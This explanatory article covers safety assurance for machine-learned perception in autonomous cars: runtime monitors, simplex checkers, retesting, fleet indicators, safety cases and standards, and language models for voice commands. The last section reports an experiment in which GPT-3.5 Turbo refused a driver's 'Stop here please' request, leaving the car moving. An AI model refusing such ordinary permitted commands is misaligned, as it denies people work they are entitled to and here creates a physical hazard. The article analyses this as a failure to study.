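A monitor can do better if it learns from examples of the detector's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to recognise images in which a detector had missed at least one person. The monitor compares the detector's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in a collection of everyday photographs. When the monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people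 in the images the monitor accepted. Three novelty methods raised the figure to only about 65%.

The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In bad weather the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including sketches and cartoons, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts these results. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

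### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of novel images and 1% of ordinary ones, and one image in 10,000 is novel. In a million images, about 28 hours of driving at ten images per second, 100 are novel and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary images. So 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.9%, and a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary images.

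One remedy for false alarms is persistence, responding only after, say, five alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from image to image, five in a row would occur about once in 32 years of driving. If detections were also independent, a novel encounter lasting one second would still trigger the response with a probability of 97%.

But the same shadow or reflection usually appears in many successive images. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Without the rule, a new series of false alarms begins every 100 seconds on average. About two thirds of these series last for at least five images, so the rule only lengthens the average interval to about 150 seconds. If novel encounters last two seconds each, there is one every five and a half hours, and the car still responds to about 130 false series for each novel encounter. Teams therefore need to measure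 how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

The other remedy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm raises the probability that the image is novel from 0.01% to 0.9%. That may justify slowing down slightly, but not emergency braking in dense traffic. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 21 to 14 metres. This roughly makes up for the 7 metres the car travels while it waits for five alarms. If the alarms continue, the car can increase its distance from others, switch to a backup function or stop in a safe place. Asking remote staff for help at every alarm would risk a backlog like the one during the San Francisco power failure.

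Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built persistence into a formal rule for a simulated pedestrian detector. While a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of images. A program translates the rule into a monitor that needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden people, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of these 29, the detector lost a tracked pedestrian for 12 images because of glare. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

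The catch rate of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also defined a failure as a violation of the rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high catch rate unsurprising. The rule applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so the monitor raises no alarm for a person the detector never reports. There were no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but this is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scenario, or about two an hour if a scenario lasted a minute.

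### A simple checker that can override

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture with three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The architecture doesn't try to judge whether the network is right. Engineers can test the simple parts or even prove their properties, while the complex controller does most of the driving.

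Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply this idea to obstacle detection. Their checker groups lidar points by geometry, without machine learning, and is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. The guarantee sets a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres (invented figures), with the reaction time and braking used above. The checker finds a child one metre tall at up to 40 metres, which is far enough to stop from more than 70 km/h. It finds a person lying on the road, 30 centimetres high, only within 5 metres, which limits the speed to 20 km/h.

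In simulation, researchers made a learned driving system ignore a parked obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. The checker also stopped the car in nine of ten runs when the obstacle was beside the lane and posed no danger. A graded version, which uses the learned system's lane detection and only releases the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, let the car complete seven of ten runs. In a separate experiment, the checker sent the obstacle's position to a planner, which found a way past in 29 of 39 runs.

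A checker that uses learned information can fail at the same time as the detector it monitors. Bansal and colleagues prohibit the checker from using anything the monitored detector depends on. For example, if one learned step removes "road surface" points from the lidar data and both detectors use the result, a single error can hide a person from both. They allow lane detection because obstacle detection doesn't depend on it. However, if the lane estimate is wrong when the learned detector misses an obstacle, the graded version may only slow down where the simpler one would have braked. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

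### Testing the monitor together with the function

A monitor needs its own test goal, and it must be tested on cases where the function fails. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of missed pedestrians, a team needs 59 misses, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, collecting 59 misses takes about 59,000 encounters. Engineers can save time by causing failures on purpose, but the monitor may catch these more easily than natural ones. They need a separate test for false alarms in ordinary driving, using the measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022): the hazard removed, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability.

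If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of the misses, one person in 20,000 remains undetected. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, and the monitor catches 95% of the rest, the combined rate is about one in 6,900, nearly three times as high. Such causes are easy to overlook. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a frozen image or a shifted calibration can affect the combined sensor data while each sensor still appears healthy. A novelty monitor may also miss a frozen image because the image resembles familiar data. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) gives the monitor the same inputs as the function, so bad input can cause both to fail. A monitor with its own sensor and a different method offers better protection against shared failures.

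The catch rate can also fall when the function improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested five training stages of a simulated driving network in 2,400 scenarios each. They recorded each drive without a monitor, then repeated it with a lidar-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

| Double the usual number of vehicles | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
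|---|---|---|---|
| Second training stage | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth training stage | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The better-trained network caused fewer crashes by itself, but more of them were of a kind the monitor could not prevent, so the car as a whole became less safe. Averaged over all traffic levels, multiplying the new network's crash rate by the old monitor's failure rate gives a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the measured rate was 0.174. These cars crashed far more often than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common. Their result does show that a team can't assume that an old catch rate still holds for a new version of the function.

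### Monitoring the whole fleet

A fleet collects evidence much faster than a single car, but serious injuries should be too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Manufacturers therefore also need leading indicators, which change before people get hurt. A safety performance indicator is such a measure with a limit, chosen to test an assumption in the safety argument.

For the example car, one indicator could be the number of people the lidar reports but the camera misses. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day and meet 2.5 pedestrians per kilometre. If the camera misses one pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, the fleet records about 500 misses a day. If an update raises this to 600, the change is visible within a day, because chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 45. By contrast, at the accepted rate of one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, the same fleet would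 cause one such injury every 500 days. People still have to check a sample of the recorded misses, since some will be lidar errors, and the indicator leaves out anyone both sensors miss.

Monitors that are too unreliable to control the brakes can still select images for review. Only 0.9% of the alarms in the base-rate example are correct, but novel images are about 94 times as common among flagged images as in a random selection. Reviewers can't look at every flagged image, because 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would produce nearly 2.9 million of them daily. Yang and Wang propose storing the input, the wrong output and the violated rule for each alarm, so that developers can retrain on these cases or correct the rule. Developers need other sources, such as reports from passengers, remote staff and the police, to learn of surprises that trigger no monitor.

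Before its release, new software can also run in the fleet in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data while the old version controls the car. This tests the new version on current roads without exposing anyone to its mistakes. As with reprocessed recordings, its decisions can't affect how the car moves, so the team still needs closed-loop tests. Because cars usually upload only the cases where the two versions disagree, the team should also label a random sample.

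Suppose version 8 of the pedestrian detector finds 400 people whom version 7 missed, but misses 250 whom version 7 found (invented figures). Version 8 finds 150 more people overall, but the 250 new misses matter more in deciding whether to release it. If 120 of those 250 people use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for wheelchair users, and the team should not release it.

### What to retest after retraining

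Retraining can change the detector's behaviour in any situation, so a team should rerun all automated tests on recordings and in simulation, which mainly take computing time, and add some new data.

Repeating every test on the proving ground may take too long. A sensible selection would include the scenarios related to the change, those that earlier versions failed, those with the most severe outcomes, and a random sample of the rest. If retraining has made the function fail in 20 of 400 scenarios, a random sample of 59 has a more than 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it fails in only one, the chance is about 15%. The random sample is therefore likely to reveal widespread damage but will probably miss a single new weakness, which the team is more likely to find in the silent trial.

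The monitors also need new settings, even if their code is unchanged. The boxes around the old network's activations do not fit the new network, and a conformal threshold applies only to the version it was calibrated for. After updating both, the team has to measure the monitors' catch rates again on the new version's failures.

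## How is the evidence combined into a decision to release?

By the end of testing, the pedestrian detector's team has results from recordings, simulations and real drives, perhaps a few proofs, and measured catch rates for its monitors. No single result shows whether the car is ready for release, so the team has to combine them in a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular context. Regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

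A small part of the safety case for the example car could look like this:

- **Claim:** Perception misses at most one pedestrian in a million encounters.
- **Argument:** Camera and lidar each miss at most one in 1,000, and the car reacts if either reports a person.
- **Evidence:** Each completed 3,000 encounters without a miss.
- **Assumptions:** The two fail independently, the encounters represent the whole ODD, and the car contains the versions that the team tested.

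The claim also depends on assumptions, so it can be false even if the evidence is flawless. Engineers therefore write the assumptions next to the claims that need them. Many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that places the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the process behind SMIRK's safety case, provides a reusable argument for each stage of developing a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues later applied it to a detector of stop signs on British roads, in a teaching example with no measured results. The last column of the table adds one way each claim could fail.

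| Stage | Claim | Evidence in the example | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector's requirements follow from the car's | Within 80 m, correct detection in 95% of frames; false detections in under 1% of frames; position within 1.2 m | The car drives on faster roads than the analysis assumed |
| 2. Network requirements | A network that meets its targets also meets the requirements from stage 1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare | The score is high although distances are wrong |
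| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Checks of labels, sign types and weather | The images come from another country |
| 4. Learning | The network and its training suit the task | A development log and internal test results | Training starts from a truck's network, whose camera sat higher |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on unseen data | Independent tests, and proofs for limited changes | The simulated fog does not resemble real fog |
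| 6. Deployment | The network still meets the requirements in the car | Tests repeated on the car's computer | Compression makes the network less accurate |

All the later tests can miss an error made in the first stage. With gentle braking of 3 m/s² and half a second to react, a car can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling at about 74 km/h or less. If the manufacturer later allows the car on faster roads, the detector can pass every test and still report the sign too late. The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, a limit of 1% of frames allows 360 false detections an hour. A later component has to filter these out, and the safety case needs evidence about that component too.

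The second stage measures error by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes in the image (IoU) instead of in metres. Suppose a sign 75 centimetres wide appears 9.4 pixels wide at a distance of 80 metres. If the predicted box is one pixel too small in width and height, the IoU is still 0.80, which usually counts as a correct detection. But a car that works out distance from the width of the box would place the sign at about 90 metres, an error of nearly 10 metres when the requirement allows only 1.2. Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that whenever the overlap is below the network's target, the distance limit is also violated. But the argument depends on the converse, that whenever the distance limit is violated, the overlap is also below the target.

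The images for the third stage come from Germany. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, but most of the remaining signs stand on the right-hand side of the road, while British signs mostly stand on the left. A network that has learned to rely on signs being on the right would do well on any test with images from the same source. The requirements also name six features, such as rain and glare, with three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations. The data should include every combination that can occur, but the example reports only that heavy rain was too rare and that synthetic images filled the gap.

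The main claim depends on all six stages, so a very strong result in one can't make up for a failure in another. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each stage's claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. A failed claim removes the support for releasing the car until the team repairs the argument, but it doesn't prove that the car is dangerous.

The process can also return to an earlier stage after release. During clinical use, users of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer found that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The hazard analysis from the first stage had not included this hazard, and the finding led to a review of that analysis.

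AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it goes into use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn from rewards, and demonstrates the adapted method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding or running out of energy.

### What the main documents require

AMLAS covers one component, so developers combine it with standards for the whole vehicle. Four documents address different parts of the decision to release.

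| Document | Main contribution | Edition | What developers must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Evaluation of residual risk, followed by a recommendation on release | First edition, 2022; second in preparation | A method for turning accepted harm into limits for components |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety lifecycle for AI components in road vehicles | First edition, 2024 | The limits that the AI component has to meet |
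| UL 4600 | Requirements for the safety case as a whole | Third edition, 2023 | Test methods and pass thresholds |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Guidance on analysing AI systems with formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Second final draft, 2026 | The level of risk to accept |

The first edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), describes itself as a general argument framework. It has separate clauses for evaluating residual risk, recommending release and observing the system in operation. ISO listed a replacement as a working draft in July 2026.

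*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers can't rely on ISO 26262 alone. Its example is a driver-assistance function that allows hands-free driving on suitable roads. If perception wrongly judges a road suitable, the function switches on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, this hazard received the lowest class because the driver remains responsible, and that class calls only for ordinary quality management. The ISO 21448 analysis found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries and was not always easy to control, so it required an assessment of residual risk.

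ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It shifts much of the focus from program code to data and development tools. Werling and colleagues point out a gap between it and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the vehicle's accepted risk into limits for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends this division for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. A team could therefore follow both documents and still have no justified threshold for its pedestrian detector.

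Redundancy posed a further problem. ISO 26262 allows developers to relax the requirements for parallel components only if each could meet the safety requirement alone. No camera, lidar or radar channel can do this with certainty, so BMW had to develop each channel to the full requirements, even though the car needs only two of the three to work.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires an independently assessed safety case for the complete autonomous product, including its maintenance and operation. It also requires safety performance indicators for use after release. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so compliance depends heavily on the quality of the argument and of its assessors.

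ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, which covers all industries, has taken longer. ISO/IEC (2025) sent the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Developers can use the document's guidance on methods to plan an analysis, but they still need an acceptance criterion for their particular vehicle.

### The aviation route

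Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and agree with the manufacturer in advance on how to demonstrate compliance. In the US, by contrast, car makers certify their own vehicles. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Authorities therefore control software mainly through its development process, and set stricter requirements when an error would have worse consequences.

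A learned function does not fit this process, because developers cannot trace each parameter to a written requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which sets objectives for the data, the training, the trained model and its implementation in the aircraft. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, which covered only Level 1, where machine learning assists a human. A second issue of the guidance in 2024 added Level 2, where human and machine work as a team.

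The engineering associations SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard for aviation, ARP6983 (SAE) or ED-324 (EUROCAE). Its drafts concentrate on models that learn before they enter service and then stay fixed, which makes this route to release narrower than the one for cars. Aviation began with functions that leave a pilot in charge, while driverless taxis already operate. Even a careful, well-documented development process doesn't make up for a high measured error rate, so a runway detector that is wrong in a fifth of images needs a different use, a backup or a better network.

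### How BMW reached approval

BMW has published the reasoning behind its approved Level 3 traffic-jam system, the Personal Pilot L3, which manufacturers rarely do. The framework described by Werling and colleagues supported the system's development, release and regulatory approval. The figures they give are again only examples.

1. BMW defines what the product does and how much harm is acceptable. The car has to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers, with an added safety factor, at each of three levels: any injury, severe or worse, and fatal. Collisions that other road users cause and the car cannot prevent do not count.
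2. Engineers list combinations of traffic scenario and dangerous behaviour. They leave out the causes at first, because late braking has the same consequences whether rain or a software fault causes it.
3. For each combination, they accept the risk, change the product or set a safety requirement.
4. They design and build the system, and verify that it implements the design correctly.
5. They estimate the remaining risk in each scenario and add up the results. BMW can release the system if the total meets the criterion from the first step.
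6. After release, staff compare the fleet's behaviour with the assumptions.

Three examples show the choice in the third step. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours even if the car never reacted. That is 0.4% of the human rate of 150, so the engineers accept the risk. For automatic lane changes, the required failure rate looks unrealistic with the planned sensors, so they remove the function. The car encounters a stationary car partly blocking its lane once in 50 hours, and one encounter in ten would cause a death if it didn't react. If this scenario may cause at most one death per billion hours, the car may fail in only one encounter in two million, so the design uses three kinds of sensor.

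Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of scenarios, so the argument for release also depends on monitoring. In their example, a team works around the clock to examine every case where a car stopped itself because it could not continue safely. If incidents cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which applies to this kind of system, requires such monitoring.

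This is a coherent way to get from evidence to approval, but outsiders can judge only the method, because BMW has not published the complete safety case. Three of the four people who wrote the paper work for BMW or for engineering firms. Field data may also remain limited. Because demand is weak, BMW is not offering the system on the facelifted 7 Series, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026), although development continues.

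### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, because writers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She prefers that analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The best-known failure of a safety case supports her argument. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise because those involved already assumed it was safe.

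Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams often write the case at the end of development and sometimes draw the diagrams only to document decisions they have already made. The diagrams show the structure of an argument but give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

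Their framework builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that records objections, called defeaters, as part of the argument. For the claim that the pedestrian detector misses at most one person in 1,000, a defeater could be "The test included nobody in workwear." The team has to refute it with new tests, narrow the claim, or accept it openly as residual risk. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the company Wayve, add a checklist for finding problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment during requirements work, testing and operation. They apply it to an end-to-end driving system. The checklist makes omissions less likely but cannot prove that none remain, and Chen and colleagues say that handling confirmation bias is still a weakness of Assurance 2.0.

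Independent review addresses the bias more directly, and a team can measure how well it works. Suppose two reviewers examine the same safety case separately, and the first finds 20 defects, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects, which suggests that the second reviewer's 15 are about half of all the defects and that the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different defects, so there are about five that neither reviewer found. The real number is probably higher, since both reviewers tend to find the obvious defects and overlook the same subtle ones.

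A safety case also needs updating whenever the system changes. If version 8 of the detector replaces version 7, the team should mark every claim that relies on tests of version 7 as unsupported until the team has new results or a reason why the old ones still apply. Updating the case by hand is tedious, and Chen and colleagues propose spreadsheets from which software can redraw the diagrams.

Empirical evidence on safety cases for learned functions comes mainly from case studies. Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients. In the sepsis project, doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe, and the result changed how the model was trained. Paterson and colleagues value the SMIRK study because Borg and colleagues, who ran it, were independent of York. However, Borg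 and colleagues accepted a result that broke one of their own written limits. These studies show that teams can use the process and that it can expose mistakes, but they do not measure whether it prevents accidents.

The criticism is therefore strongest against a case that the development team writes late and keeps confidential. A regulator could respond by requiring that reviewers with no stake in the release date search for defeaters, and that the manufacturer publish the defeaters it has accepted. Replacing safety cases with a fixed list of tests would not solve the problem for learned functions, because no standard has an agreed list or thresholds.

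### When the supplier holds the evidence

All these arguments assume that the manufacturer can examine how the learned function was made. This is often impossible with a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. A car maker may buy access to a model that an AI company built for general use. The AI company then holds most of the evidence for the third and fourth stages of AMLAS, which cover data and training. Paterson and colleagues note that their work is not primarily about large language models.

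Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested what a buyer can still find out. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, passes the text to a language model and runs the driving command the model selects. They tested each of four models with 30 spoken commands for motorway, intersection and parking scenarios.

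| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h in the longest delay | Same command as a simple keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 1,460 m | 19 of 30 |

Even the fastest model was too slow for a command that has to take effect immediately. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason step by step before they answer are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion is too broad, because it rests on one such model and an abandoned trial of a second. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and faster ones may pass the same test.

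The last column does not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the keyword rule selected a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same. Each model received a separate live recording, so some differences come from the speech recognition. In one run, the speech recognition reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to the single word "you". The model still correctly told the car to stop, but it can't have derived that command from the driver's words.

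The most serious error occurred when the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, but here a refusal would have kept the car moving. One such case shows that the hazard exists, but 30 commands are too few to estimate its frequency precisely. Even if a model answered all 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its refusal rate would be almost one in ten.

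Feakins and colleagues also drew up an incomplete safety argument for delayed steering, with one branch for slow responses and another for responses that do not match human intentions, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls a problem of value alignment. The specification suggests measures such as adversarial testing, stated values and reward modelling. A car maker can test the model and give it written instructions, but changing its training is expensive and usually up to the supplier. Written instructions are weak evidence because they depend on the same model whose behaviour is in doubt.

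The buyer can make up for some of the missing evidence by contract. It needs a fixed model version, notice before any change, and access to the supplier's relevant test results, preferably through an independent assessor if the supplier wants to keep them secret. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the buyer may have tested a version that cars no longer use.

The rest has to come from the design of the car. The language model could suggest a destination or a more relaxed driving style, while a separate system that the manufacturer can verify decides whether and when to act. Safety-critical commands should not pass through the language model. In the experiment, the simple keyword rule handled "Stop here please" correctly.
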